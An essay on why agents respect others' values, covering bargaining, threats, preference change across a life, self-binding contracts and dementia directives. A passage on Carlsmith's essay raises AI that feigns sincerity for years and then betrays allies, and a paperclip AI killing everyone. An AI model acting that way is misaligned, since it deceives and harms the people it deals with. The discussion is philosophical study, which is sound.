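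Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) argues that one should help groups with different values when this takes little sacrifice, unless those groups prove uncooperative. Its example is a university fair at which two clubs promote rival text editors. If a club spends an hour organising the fair, each club gets 10 sign-ups, but if it spends the hour on its own stall, it gets 15 and the other gets none. Each club thinks the other does harm, so it counts each of its rival's sign-ups as a loss of half a sign-up. If both help to organise, each scores 20 − 10 = 10. If both work on their own stalls, each scores only 15 − 7.5 = 7.5. They therefore gain by cooperating, even though each would prefer the other not to exist. But if each counted a rival's sign-up as the loss of a whole sign-up, both would score 0 either way and gain nothing by cooperating.

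Compromise works best when each side can get most of what it wants without taking everything. Tomasik imagines people who want to preserve wild ecosystems and people who want to end the suffering in them fighting for control of the future. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each can expect 50 from fighting. But the preservationists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. If so, an agreement to remove much of the suffering while keeping what the preservationists value most might be worth 60 to each side.

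Some agents would rather fight than compromise. Suppose an agent values resources in proportion to the square of its share. Half of the resources is then worth a quarter as much to it as all of them, while a 50% chance of getting them all is worth half as much. The agent will therefore prefer a fight it has an even chance of winning to an even split. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers how far trades like these could improve the long-term future. Trades work well when groups want different resources. For example, people with fairly ordinary ideas of a good life might take the Milky Way and leave the other accessible galaxies to people who want as much happiness as possible. Trades also work when the same resources can serve both groups, as when one group cares about bliss and another about wisdom, and they might create a society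 of beings who have both. But trade achieves much less if each group always wants more of the same resources and has its own specific use for them. For instance, two people who think worship matters most but believe in different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who cares nothing about animals can threaten to mistreat many of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. Forethought points out that the world will probably be worse by the animal lover's standards than if the other person had never been involved, whether or not the animal lover gives in. It also warns that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, threats could destroy most of the future's value even if people used only a small share of resources to carry them out.

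A person who respects others' preferences in order to cooperate therefore needs a way to distinguish threats from ordinary conflicts of interest. She can't do this just by asking whether she would be better off if the other party didn't exist. The woodland group would be better off without the buildings group, even if the two keep to a truce, because it could then win the whole town for one unit. The difference is that the buildings group wants converts for its own purposes, whereas the person making the threat has no use for mistreated animals except to get paid. It usually makes sense to settle with someone like the buildings group, but paying the person who makes the threat encourages more threats.

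### A norm that protects its supporters

People can also benefit from a general habit of respecting each other's preferences, without making a deal with anyone specific. Suppose whichever faction governs a country can ban a practice that a minority cherishes. The governing faction gains 2 from the ban, and the minority loses 10. A faction that expects to be the minority as often as it governs can expect to lose 10 for every 2 it gains, so it would do better if everyone followed a rule against such bans.

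The faction would do better still if it broke the rule while everyone else followed it. Center on Long-Term Risk replies that each breach weakens cooperative norms for everyone. Whether that outweighs the gain from a breach depends on how much a single breach matters. If the faction expects to be the vulnerable minority on ten later occasions, imposing a ban now is a mistake if it raises the chance of facing a ban on each occasion by more than 2 percentage points. An effect that large is quite plausible for a governing party, but much less so for a private citizen in a country of millions, whose intolerance will hardly affect how anyone treats her later.

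### Those who have nothing to offer

The benefits of trade and of avoiding conflict give me a reason to respect someone only if that person, or someone acting for them, can help or harm me. Tomasik accepts this. He says that in a compromise "those with more power get more of what they want", and he sees no way around it. If winning were worth 100 and the people who want to end wild-animal suffering had a one in ten chance of winning, their opponents could expect 90 from fighting and would reject any compromise that gave them less. If the people who want to end wild-animal suffering had no chance of winning, they could expect nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk holds that the reasons for helping other value systems are stronger when those systems are more powerful. This may be good strategy, but it gives the least protection to the weakest people, who need it most.

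The norm extends a little further, since a governing faction may protect a weak minority because it could one day be weak itself. But the norm doesn't protect those whose position the faction will never share. Forethought notes that much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves, and that some groups can't. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organise or go on strike. Neither can people who don't yet exist. Someone else can bargain for them, as Victoria does for animals when she makes her agreement with Paul. But the animals benefit only because she already cares about them, which the cooperation argument gave her no reason to do.

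Correlated choice might fill part of this gap. Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote a section of the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers a woman who saves a stranger from drowning. Even if the stranger can never repay her, her choice may be evidence that others would help her when she needs it. Oesterheld doubts that most people are similar enough for this to matter often. We may also know what people think about when they see someone drowning, and that it has nothing to do with decision theory. He thinks the argument is stronger if there is a multiverse, since it would probably contain many agents who reason exactly as he does but have different values. That would give him a reason to respect what those agents value, though this would help chickens only if some of those agents cared about them.

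Another reply is that it is hard to be trustworthy only when it benefits you. Center on Long-Term Risk advises against secretly working against other people's values, because one slip could damage your reputation and your deception might show in ways you don't realise. If a secret betrayal would gain you 2 units of value and discovery would lose you 100, a 3 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make the betrayal a mistake. The essay concludes that it is best to actually want to help other value systems, whether or not anyone finds out.

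This is a good reason not to cheat a partner in secret, but it protects the powerless less well. A merchant can be honest with other merchants and still beat his horse. His cruelty may make the other merchants wary if they think they could one day be as helpless as the horse, but otherwise it needn't make them trust him less.

### Respect that doesn't depend on power

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) argues that we have reasons beyond strategy to respect agents with different values. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and would kill everyone to use their atoms. Carlsmith thinks a decent person differs from Clippy both in what she wants to fill the universe with and in giving some weight to other agents' preferences for their own sake. Suppose she woke up among peaceful aliens who didn't suffer but spent all their resources on paperclips. Carlsmith finds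 it very plausible that she should mostly leave them alone, even if she could take over and put those resources to better use. He also thinks we should help such agents, on their own terms, when we would give up little by doing so.

Carlsmith thinks much of this respect consists in observing boundaries. He imagines a kind and law-abiding sect whose members fill their gardens and garages with paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but what the sect does with its own property is its own business. This tolerance doesn't extend to sadists who want to use their gardens as torture chambers. It also doesn't require the neighbours to be pleased if the sect comes to control most of the future's resources by entirely fair means. Carlsmith thinks turning nearly all of those resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. But he sharply distinguishes competing with people who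 want different things from defending oneself against people who break the basic rules.

Wei Dai objected that we shouldn't share power with AIs whose values differ from ours until we have worked out whether doing so is right. He argued that we can always share power later, but if we do it too early we may be unable to correct the mistake. Carlsmith replied that a few programmers could use the same argument to give power only to themselves, promising to include the rest of humanity later if they decided they should. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* also opposes letting one person's wants determine the future, and recommends passing the choice to the right decision process. Dai thought the cases differed, partly because other people wouldn't trust the programmers, so refusing to share power would cause conflict. This reason is strategic and applies only while the others are strong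 enough to resist.

Carlsmith agrees that tolerance has practical benefits, but notes that they often depend on the parties having roughly comparable power. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, suggested that advanced AI might make these benefits temporary. Few people can act sincere for years and then betray their allies as soon as circumstances change, but an AI might be able to. It might also make copies of itself instead of looking for allies. Carl Shulman replied to one part of this worry, suggesting that two AIs unable to verify each other's intentions could jointly build a third AI to carry out their agreement, and take turns handing over their resources to it in small amounts. This might make their agreements reliable, but it wouldn't give either AI a reason to make one with somebody who had nothing to offer.

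Even if Carlsmith is right that we should respect other agents' preferences whether or not we gain by it, the cooperation argument gives people who don't accept that duty a reason to respect those preferences. It can also justify more help than the duty requires. The text-editor clubs, for example, both gain by finding each other new members, though nobody would call this a moral obligation. The argument also gives stronger agents a reason to make concessions to aims they consider worthless, if the agents who hold those aims have enough power. But it can't replace the duty, because it gives Clippy no reason to spare people who can't resist.

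### What this means for past and future selves

In the town example, one unit was enough to win every resident from an opponent that spent nothing. A person's future self is in a similar position to that opponent. When a woman of thirty tries to shape what she will want at sixty, her older self can't campaign against her, so avoiding a contest gives her no reason to hold back. She may still worry that her older self will undo her work, as Vera's older self did by felling the trees. But her older self doesn't exist yet, so it can't offer to leave the work alone in return for a concession.

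Trade has a similar problem. Ord describes something like a trade within one person. Alex would love to fly to Paris but worries about the carbon emissions, so he flies and pays to offset twice as much carbon as the flight produces. This satisfies both his wish to travel and his moral concern, which he has at the same time. Blandine can't make a bargain like this with her younger self, who can no longer do anything for her in return.

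Wanting to be trusted gives people a reason to respect some of their past selves' choices. Paul would be unwise to make a long agreement with someone who abandons her promises whenever her preferences change. If Victoria wants people to make such agreements with her, she has a reason to do what her earlier selves promised, even after she stops caring about the goals behind those promises. This reason applies to commitments to other people and perhaps to public ones, such as Austin Chen's confirmation, but not to Blandine's private wish to play in a band, since nobody will trust her less for studying physics.

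Carlsmith's kind of respect doesn't depend on power, so a self's inability to retaliate is no reason to deny it respect. But boundaries are harder to define between selves. The paperclip sect's neighbours can respect its preferences by staying out of its gardens, whereas Vera's selves share one estate, so anything she plants at thirty is on land that will also be hers at sixty.

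## Choices that create, prevent or bind a later self's preferences

Vera will love open fields at sixty whatever she does with her land at thirty, so she knows which later preferences to consider. People deciding whether to marry, emigrate or have children often don't know this, because their choice partly determines what they will want later. Each option leads to a later self with its own opinion of the choice.

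In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist considers a bachelor who is thinking of getting married. He will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. In Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), a philosopher can take a post in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and he would come to prefer whichever life he chose. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call choices like the philosopher's self-reinforcing and choices like the bachelor's self-frustrating.

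Pettigrew gives the example of Cheragh, who has had a great novel in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would think the book a failure and wish she had never bothered. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would wish she had written it. She would regret either choice, so she can't decide by trying to avoid regret.

### Letting each self judge its own life

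Bykvist shows that two natural ideas about a person's good can conflict in such cases. One of his examples can be put in terms of marriage, with positive numbers for lives the man likes, negative numbers for lives he dislikes, and zero for indifference.

| | His rating of single life | His rating of married life |
|---|---|---|
| **If he stays single** | 0 | −2 |
| **If he marries** | 8 | 6 |

Suppose a man is deciding whether to marry, and he will prefer single life whatever he does. This suggests that single life is better for him. But suppose also that he will like his life if he marries and be indifferent to it if he stays single. This suggests that marriage would be good for him and single life wouldn't be.

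Bykvist gives up the first idea. He thinks each possible self should have a say only about the life it leads, so the man should compare the single man's 0 for single life with the married man's 6 for married life. The married man's 6 rates his whole life, including any regret about his lost freedom, so subtracting something for that regret would count it twice.

The idea that Bykvist rejects has another fault, which appears when there are three possible lives. Suppose the selves in lives 1 and 2 both prefer life 1 to life 2, the selves in lives 2 and 3 both prefer life 2 to life 3, and the selves in lives 3 and 1 both prefer life 3 to life 1. If one life were better than another whenever the selves in both preferred it, life 1 would be better than life 2, life 2 better than life 3, and life 3 better than life 1. This can happen even when each self's preferences are consistent.

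Consulting only the preferences the philosopher will actually have doesn't help either. If he moves to Oxford, he will prefer Oxford, and if he moves to Sweden, he will prefer Sweden. He would have to know what he was going to do before he could work out what he should do.

Bykvist simplifies by assuming that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, so he leaves out the self who has to choose. Pettigrew's weighted average includes that self. Suppose Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel, and now rates having it at 8 and not having it at 5. If she writes it, she will later rate having it at 4 and not having it at 6. If she doesn't, she will later rate not having it at 3 and having it at 7. With equal weights on her present and later selves, writing scores 6 and not writing scores 4, so she should write it. The average excludes her later ratings of the option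 she didn't choose, 6 and 7, which are why she would regret either choice.

### Being glad afterwards

People often make decisions by imagining how they will feel about them later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she could work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should. This reasoning looks excellent, but a fourteen-year-old girl could use it to conclude that she should have a baby now, because she will love the child and be glad that he exists. She will probably also be glad if she waits until she is older, so the reasoning supports waiting too.

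Harman sets aside cases in which the gladness would be a mistake, as when a drug makes someone delighted with terrible decisions or an explorer comes home with misleading evidence of a great discovery. The girl's case is harder because it would be reasonable for her to be glad she had her son. Harman suggests that the argument relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, under which you should already prefer something if you reasonably expect that you will reasonably prefer it later and will be no worse placed to judge it than you are now. Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs because they regard a well-informed later self as a kind of expert.

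The girl's later self won't be an expert on when to have children. She will prefer having had her son because she loves him, and nobody loves him yet. Her love will make her gladness reasonable, but it won't show that early motherhood was the better choice. Harman's gladness about the paper is more useful as evidence because it mostly reflects how the two evenings would compare. The method is least reliable for choices that create a new attachment, which include many of the biggest choices people make.

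Pettigrew goes further and thinks this kind of reasoning is always mistaken, because it compares one later self's ratings of two lives. He imagines a cafeteria with two menus. The first starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and ends with the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and ends with the chocolate. You will be glad you got chocolate if you choose the second menu, and you will wish you had chocolate if you choose the first. You should still choose the first, since you will love what you eat.

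His account works less well for Deborah, who wants a child and has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the child will not face this risk. Either way, she will love her child and wouldn't swap it for another. Pettigrew assumes that she would be equally content as either mother, so her present preference for a healthy child determines what she should do. But suppose she now rates conceiving at once at 2 and waiting at 9. If she conceived now, she would come to rate her life at 10, because worry had brought her and the child closer. If she waited, she would rate it at 9. Conceiving now would then score 10 − 8w, where w is the weight on her present self, and waiting would score 9. On his account, she should therefore conceive now if w is below 1/8. Few people would accept this at any weight, presumably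 because they are thinking more about the child's life than about Deborah's satisfaction.

### Wanting what one already has

If a good life is one that gives you what you want, you can improve your life by changing what you want. Bykvist notices how easy this would be if wanting something just meant preferring it to its absence, and getting what you want were always good for you. You could make your life better by acquiring a strong desire not to have a headache on each day when you don't have one. He avoids this result by counting only what a person has a positive attitude towards, since most people merely feel neutral about not having a headache.

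This doesn't rule out more thorough engineering. Suppose a man rates his present life at 3 and could, with years of effort, build a life that he would rate at 7. A pill would make him rate his present life at 9. If we compare only how each self would rate its own life, he should take the pill. On Pettigrew's rule, the pill scores 9 − 6w and the effort scores 7, where w is the weight given to his present self, so he should take the pill if w is less than a third.

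Dorsey, who defended concern for one's past selves, holds that engineering oneself to want what one already has is not an achievement of prudence. This is easy to accept when the change comes from a pill. But people usually admire a pianist who loses the use of a hand and gradually comes to love teaching, though she has also learned to want a life that was available to her anyway. Bykvist could treat the two cases differently, because he assumes that the preferences he counts have passed some test of rationality, autonomy and authenticity. His view then depends heavily on that test, since it determines which changes in preference may make a life better.

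### Whether preventing a change wrongs anyone

The commenter under Christiano's post compared locking in one's values to brainwashing one's later selves. The comparison fits some cases badly. Brainwashing a prisoner destroys values he already has. But if a young novelist makes sure she never comes to prefer gardening, no gardener exists whose values she could destroy. She could reply that a self who never exists has no complaint, just as parents who teach a boy to love music don't wrong the footballer he might otherwise have become.

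A claim in Viganò's book *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* (2023) seems to conflict with this reply. She holds that suicide violates the later self's right to an open present, although stronger considerations, such as relief from constant suffering, may override that right. This suggests that one can wrong a self by preventing it from existing. But if that were true in general, the philosopher who moved to Oxford would wrong the Swedish fiddler, and every serious choice anyone made would wrong many possible selves. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a person shouldn't leave herself without any later self.

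The stronger objection to fixing one's values concerns the self who does exist afterwards. The novelist at forty may be unable to reconsider her devotion to novels even if she discovers that it is making her and her family miserable. She may never complain, since whatever fixed her values might also have removed any wish to question them, but she may still have been wronged. Most people would think that a master wronged a servant if he brought her up to want nothing except to serve, however contented she was. On Viganò's view, a later self should be able to take a different path if her principles change, so it matters how the novelist protects her love of writing. Joining a writers' group and turning down a job that would leave her no time to write would still let her change her mind, unlike an operation that removed her capacity to care about anything else.

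Christiano leaned towards being generous about the kinds of value drift that have occurred over past millennia, and towards caution about sufficiently novel kinds. His reason for generosity was roughly that we could have been in the place of the people whose values had drifted. Most people alive today hold values that would have shocked their distant ancestors, and they hold them only because no ancestor could prevent the change.

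This reasoning supports drift less than it may seem to. Suppose there are ten generations, and a person doesn't know which one she will belong to. If the first generation fixes its values for ever, she has a one in ten chance that her values will govern all ten periods. If values drift, hers will govern one period for certain. The expected number of periods is one in both cases. She should prefer drift if she cares most about her own period, or if she would rather have one period for certain than a one in ten chance of all ten, but she might not if she cares strongly about how people live in a thousand years' time.

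Within a single life, generosity would cover the preference changes that come with age, love, work and illness. People have long experience of these changes and can ask those who have been through them. Nobody has such experience of a drug or device that rewrites a person's goals overnight, so caution seems reasonable even if the new goals look harmless. But novelty is only a rough guide to when to be cautious, since indoctrination is very old and a new treatment that freed people from an obsession might be welcome.

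### Signs that a change deserves respect

Better information is the most obvious sign that a later self has a good claim to her earlier self's deference, as when someone gives up eating fish after learning that fish feel pain. But Bykvist points out that a person's possible selves may disagree even with complete information, because what they want also depends on their character. The fiddler and the philosopher could know everything about both lives and still disagree about them. Information will settle the matter for a bachelor who wants marriage only if he goes on wanting it, but not for one who holds marriage as an ideal, because an ideal doesn't depend on his continuing to hold it. Bykvist, for example, wants to be honest even in a future where he has become dishonest and no longer cares.

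Some information also becomes available only after the change. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argued that a person who has never had a child can't know what it will be like for her to have one, so she can't check in advance whether the mother she would become would be wiser or just different. Paul suggested that she can still ask whether she wants to find out who she would become. This is a sensible question, but a curious person might answer yes even when the change would be bad, such as becoming an addict.

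A change in preferences that survives careful reflection seems better than one that happens unnoticed. Suppose a woman moves to a city where great wealth exists beside poverty. After a few years she has got used to the contrast and it no longer upsets her, although no argument has persuaded her that it is acceptable. Her earlier self could fairly object. But reflection relies on the values one has at the time, so if she now thinks hard about inequality, she may approve of her new calm because inequality no longer upsets her.

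One might therefore require that the earlier self approve of the change in advance and the later self approve of it afterwards. Giang, who wishes he were less serious, would probably meet this condition by spending time with the friend whose balance of seriousness and frivolity he admires. Harman describes someone thinking of joining the army reserves who would not meet it. She rather likes her habit of challenging authority, and knows that the army would make her obedient and pleased to be so. But the requirement is too strict if it rules out moral improvement that the earlier self would have hated. For example, many slave owners would have taken steps to avoid becoming abolitionists.

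Requiring both the earlier and the later self to endorse a change can also be too lax, because a series of endorsed steps can add up to a change that the earliest self would reject. For example, a woman gives away 10 per cent of her income, and each year she is content to give half a percentage point less than the year before. Each year's self approves of such a small adjustment, but after twenty years she gives nothing, which would have appalled her at the start.

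The absence of manipulation is more promising, because it concerns how the change came about and doesn't require the earlier self to like the result. A recruiter who isolates people and keeps them short of sleep will change their values whether or not he has good reasons to offer. One test is whether the change would still have happened if the reasons for it had been bad. But ordinary upbringing would often fail this test too. Aneri would absorb conformity from her police colleagues much as a child absorbs table manners, and it would be odd to say they had manipulated her.

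Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a kind of change between deciding and being moulded. A student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects that symphonies contain something valuable that she can't yet hear. She knows that her reasons for attending are incomplete, and hopes that the class will give her better ones. She does much of the work herself and can stop if she never finds that value. Her effort and her freedom to stop explain why it seems better to come to love music through a year of listening than through a pill, even if the result is the same. This process doesn't guarantee a good result, since a new member of a cult may work just as hard to appreciate its teachings.

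None of these signs is decisive, and most come in degrees, but they are more useful together. The pianist who came to love teaching learned what teaching was like, had time to think, and brought about much of the change herself. The man who takes the contentment pill can claim only that he will be pleased afterwards, and he would be pleased whatever his life was like.

### Binding a self whose preferences will change back

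A person can stop a later self from acting on its preferences instead of shaping them. Pettigrew (2021) gives an everyday example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. At one o'clock he would like to spend five minutes on social media, but he would rather not log on at all than stay for half an hour. Once he has logged on, he will want to stay for the half hour, and at 1:31 he will wish he had stopped after five minutes.

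If he foresees this, he can stay offline, which gives him his second choice. He can also install an app that logs him off after five minutes, if five minutes online is worth the trouble of the app. A third approach, resolute choice, is to make the best plan and simply follow it. Pettigrew objects that a person who was always bound by her plans could never rationally act on new preferences. Once she could plan her whole life, she would have to follow that plan until she died, and it isn't clear why "the dead hand of the past" should control her that way.

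The app seems harmless because the wish for half an hour is brief and Pettigrew disagrees with it both before and after. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, doubt that this gives the earlier self authority. They find it arbitrary to let the present self, the first self or a majority decide. If 51 of a person's 100 selves prefer something, those 51 may all be the short-sighted ones. They also quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who asks why the selves before and after an impulsive act should count for more than the self who enjoys it, since the act might be one of the best experiences of the person's life.

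Mitrouchev and Buonomo think one must first establish what makes someone the same person over time. That doesn't seem to be enough, because Pettigrew can be quite certain that he is the same person at 1:00 and 1:05 and still wonder whether the extra 25 minutes would be a waste. The better argument for the app is that he installs it himself, loses little by using it and can delete it tomorrow.

Some people will bind themselves when more is at stake. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported a trial with a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 randomly chosen customers an account that locked their money until they reached a date or savings total they chose. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, but 202 of the customers (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points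 more among customers offered the account than in the control group. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were especially likely to accept.

The trial is good evidence that some people expect to disagree with their later selves and want their present preferences to prevail, but weaker evidence that those preferences should prevail. A customer who couldn't withdraw her money may have wanted it for something important, and most of the people who received the offer turned it down. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John reported another Philippine trial, in which customers agreed to make regular deposits and chose a penalty for stopping. Savings rose on average, but 55 per cent of those who signed up defaulted and had to pay the penalty. Their earlier selves had the authority to bind them but used it badly, because they misjudged what it would take to make their later selves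 keep up the deposits.

Psychiatric Ulysses contracts, also called self-binding directives, interfere much more with a person's later choices. A woman with bipolar disorder might sign one while she is well, asking doctors to admit her to hospital during her next manic episode even if she refuses at the time. As with the app, she expects to agree with her earlier self again once the episode is over. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed comments from 565 people with bipolar disorder in a British survey and found that 82 per cent endorsed such directives. Of those, 89 per cent justified them by describing a clear shift to distorted thinking when unwell.

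These people have experienced both states, so their judgment is better evidence than a healthy stranger's guess. It shows that they regard the refusal as a symptom, so it doesn't establish that an earlier self may overrule a later one who has simply changed their mind. Most of them presumably also answered while they were well. The fact that 18 per cent didn't endorse the directives is a reason to keep them voluntary, and doctors still have to be able to tell mania from an ordinary change of plan.

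### Binding a self whose preferences won't change back

Parfit's young Russian is giving his land to the peasants, and he makes his wife promise never to let him take it back. He doesn't expect to regain his ideals if he loses them. He tells her that they are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If he is right, her middle-aged husband can't release her from the promise, because he isn't the man she made it to.

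But this way of thinking also weakens the young man's position, because his authority seems to require him to be both the same person as the later husband and a different one. He hadn't inherited the land when he signed the document, so if the man who did inherit it is somebody else, the young man was giving away another person's estate. If they are the same person, the husband can release his wife from her promise.

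Much of our sympathy for him probably comes from his ideals. Suppose instead that a young reactionary makes his wife promise never to let him give his land to the peasants, then becomes a socialist in middle age. Few people would think she must keep that promise. If the peasants ought to have the land, that is a reason to give it to them regardless of which self approves.

Pettigrew's treatment of Fernando, who can bind himself to give a tenth of his pension to charity, has a similar difficulty. Pettigrew gives a later self less weight the further its values are from the present self's. He considers this an advantage because it stops the retired Fernando from getting his way merely by wanting the money intensely. But it also means that the more strongly a later self objects, the less its objection counts, so the young reactionary could use the same rule to dismiss the socialist.

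On Viganò's view, a later self with different core principles is entitled to abandon the earlier self's plans, and would be acting inauthentically by keeping to them. Joel Feinberg, whose idea of an open future Viganò adapted, wouldn't have gone so far, since he thought that an adult's present autonomy comes before his probable future good. Even Viganò's rule might let the Russian give away his estates if he kept enough to live on, because he could follow most principles without thousands of acres.

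A person who binds herself permanently also has to imagine a later self who will want something different, and people seem to be bad at this. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people thought that their personalities, values and tastes had changed more in the past ten years than they would in the next ten. In one study, people would pay an average of $129 for a concert in ten years' time by their current favourite band, but only $80 for one in the coming week by their favourite band of ten years ago.

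Critics have asked whether people were underestimating future change or exaggerating past change. Quoidbach and his colleagues compared the predictions with a separate study that measured adults' personalities about ten years apart, and found that people had predicted too little change. The comparison didn't cover values. A group can also underpredict change without anyone reasoning badly. If everyone has a 60 per cent chance of keeping the same favourite band, each person's best guess is that theirs won't change, and 40 per cent of them will be wrong. The findings are still a reason to give less authority to a binding document if its author assumed that she would stay much the same. That reason doesn't apply to the young Russian, who bound himself because he expected to change. Nor do the findings show that later values are better.

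### Advance directives and dementia

The conflict is sharpest when the later self can no longer understand what the earlier one decided. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed peanut-butter sandwiches, kept painting much the same picture, and turned the pages of mysteries without following the plot. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while fully competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness once she had dementia. He asked what doctors should do if she then caught pneumonia.

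He thought that they should let her die. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes one's life as a whole a success. Margo could no longer form an opinion about her life as a whole, so the opinion in the document was her last. On this view, her earlier decision still applied because, unlike Blandine when she gave up music, she hadn't changed her mind.

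Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people often sign such documents without knowing what dementia will be like for them, and that many care less than Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape. The woman who signed may have imagined only misery and humiliation, but Margo enjoys her life and is the one who would lose it. Dresser thought Margo's present interests deserve protection even if her earlier self would have despised them. Margo's contentment, like the girl's love for her son, is real but doesn't show that her earlier self was wrong about what mattered. It differs from that love in already existing when somebody has to decide.

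Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between them in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argued that a person can still value things after losing her grasp of her life as a whole. On her account, to value something is to want it and also to think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. Many patients in the earlier stages of Alzheimer's still care in this way about their families, or about being useful to others. Jaworska thought carers should help them live by these values, even against an earlier directive. This seems right, but it gives less protection to someone like Margo if she only enjoys things and no longer values any of them.

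In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had requested euthanasia in writing some years earlier. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and relatives held her when she moved during the procedure. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may act on a written request from a patient who can no longer express her will. Refusing treatment for pneumonia is a much smaller step than euthanasia, and someone could accept Dworkin's argument about Margo and still think that no document should authorise people to hold a patient down.

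In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed 24 studies that had asked people who could still speak for themselves about their wishes more than once. In 17 of them, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same. Wishes were generally more stable among seriously ill patients than among older people without a serious illness, and wishes to refuse treatment were more stable than wishes to receive it.

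This supports relying on a recent directive when a patient is unconscious and there is no other guidance. It also means that a substantial minority of directives may be out of date, especially those people signed while healthy, so there is a good case for asking people to renew them for as long as they can. The review can't settle the dispute about Margo, because a preference counted as stable only if the person could still state it.

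## Helping others with their own goals or imposing one's own

The commenter who compared locking in one's values to brainwashing also wrote that altruism usually works best when we improve the things other people care about, not the things we care about on their behalf. The commenter gave the example of someone who thinks contraception is a sin and might try to keep women from getting it to save their souls, even though that isn't what the women want.

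Christiano objected to competing for converts mostly because the competitors waste resources. The commenter's point would apply even to a campaigner who had no rivals and succeeded at once, because it is about what she does to the women.

### Kant on other people's happiness

Immanuel Kant defended a similar rule in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He held that we have a duty to promote other people's happiness, and that we can benefit them only according to their own ideas of happiness. In his view, forcing a gift on someone because we think it will make them happy isn't beneficence. He made exceptions for young children and the insane.

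Kant allows me to refuse people things they think will make them happy, if I disagree and they have no right to them. A man who thinks his brother drinks too much needn't buy him whisky. But if he buys his brother an unwanted gym membership, he can't claim to have done him a kindness.

Kant also denied that we have a duty to make other people morally perfect. He thought a person's perfection consists in setting his own ends according to his own idea of duty, which nobody else can do for him. Others can force me to do things that serve an end, but they can't force me to adopt it. A law that stops a woman from buying contraceptives, for instance, can't make her value chastity. This is a good argument against using bans to make people virtuous. It is a weaker argument against advertising, conditioning or drugs, which may change what people want without forcing them to do anything.

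### Where help stops

Maya is thirty-five and wants to spend two years restoring a wooden fishing boat. Her brother Leo thinks this would waste her time and would like her to train as a nurse.

Leo can give Maya the means to do what she wants, such as money for timber or the use of his shed. He doesn't have to share her goal to help, any more than a librarian has to agree with the books people borrow. But if he lends her the shed and, once the boat is inside, threatens to take the shed back unless she applies to nursing school, he is no longer helping her with her goal.

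People often prefer to give what they think is good for the recipient. In *Is Altruism Paternalistic?* (2007), Fredrik Jacobsson, Magnus Johannesson and Lars Borgquist let some people give money to a diabetic who smoked, and let others give nicotine patches. Those who could give patches gave 40 per cent more on average. A smoker who wanted patches could have bought them with the money, although some smokers might have welcomed a gift they couldn't spend on cigarettes.

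Leo can also give Maya information. If he knows the keel is rotten, he should tell her, since she would want to know before buying the timber. But if he chooses which facts to tell her by their effect on her, he is no longer simply informing her. One test is whether he would have mentioned the keel if it had been sound.

Even the wording of a true statement can influence people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are the same. If one in four restorations like Maya's fails, Leo can hardly avoid influencing her with his wording, but he can tell her both that one in four fails and that three in four succeed.

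Maya might know all the relevant facts and still want something Leo considers a mistake. He can then offer her arguments, for example that hospitals badly need nurses and that she was happiest when looking after their father. He is trying to change her aim, but he will succeed only if his reasons convince her. If he keeps arguing after she has asked him to stop, hoping she will give in to keep the peace, he is no longer relying on his reasons.

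Finally, Leo could change what Maya wants without involving her judgement. He might persuade her friends to look bored whenever she mentions the boat, so that she gradually loses interest without knowing why. She may end up a contented nurse, but he won't have helped her with any goal she had. The same kind of influence can count as help if she asks for it. If Maya wants to lose her fear of deep water, a hypnotist who removes it is serving her aim, even though hypnosis doesn't work by giving her reasons.

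Whether Leo has respected Maya doesn't depend on how much she changes. A good argument might change her whole life, while her friends' yawns might only make her sell the boat a month sooner. So one can follow the commenter's advice and still try to change people's minds, as long as they get to judge the reasons.

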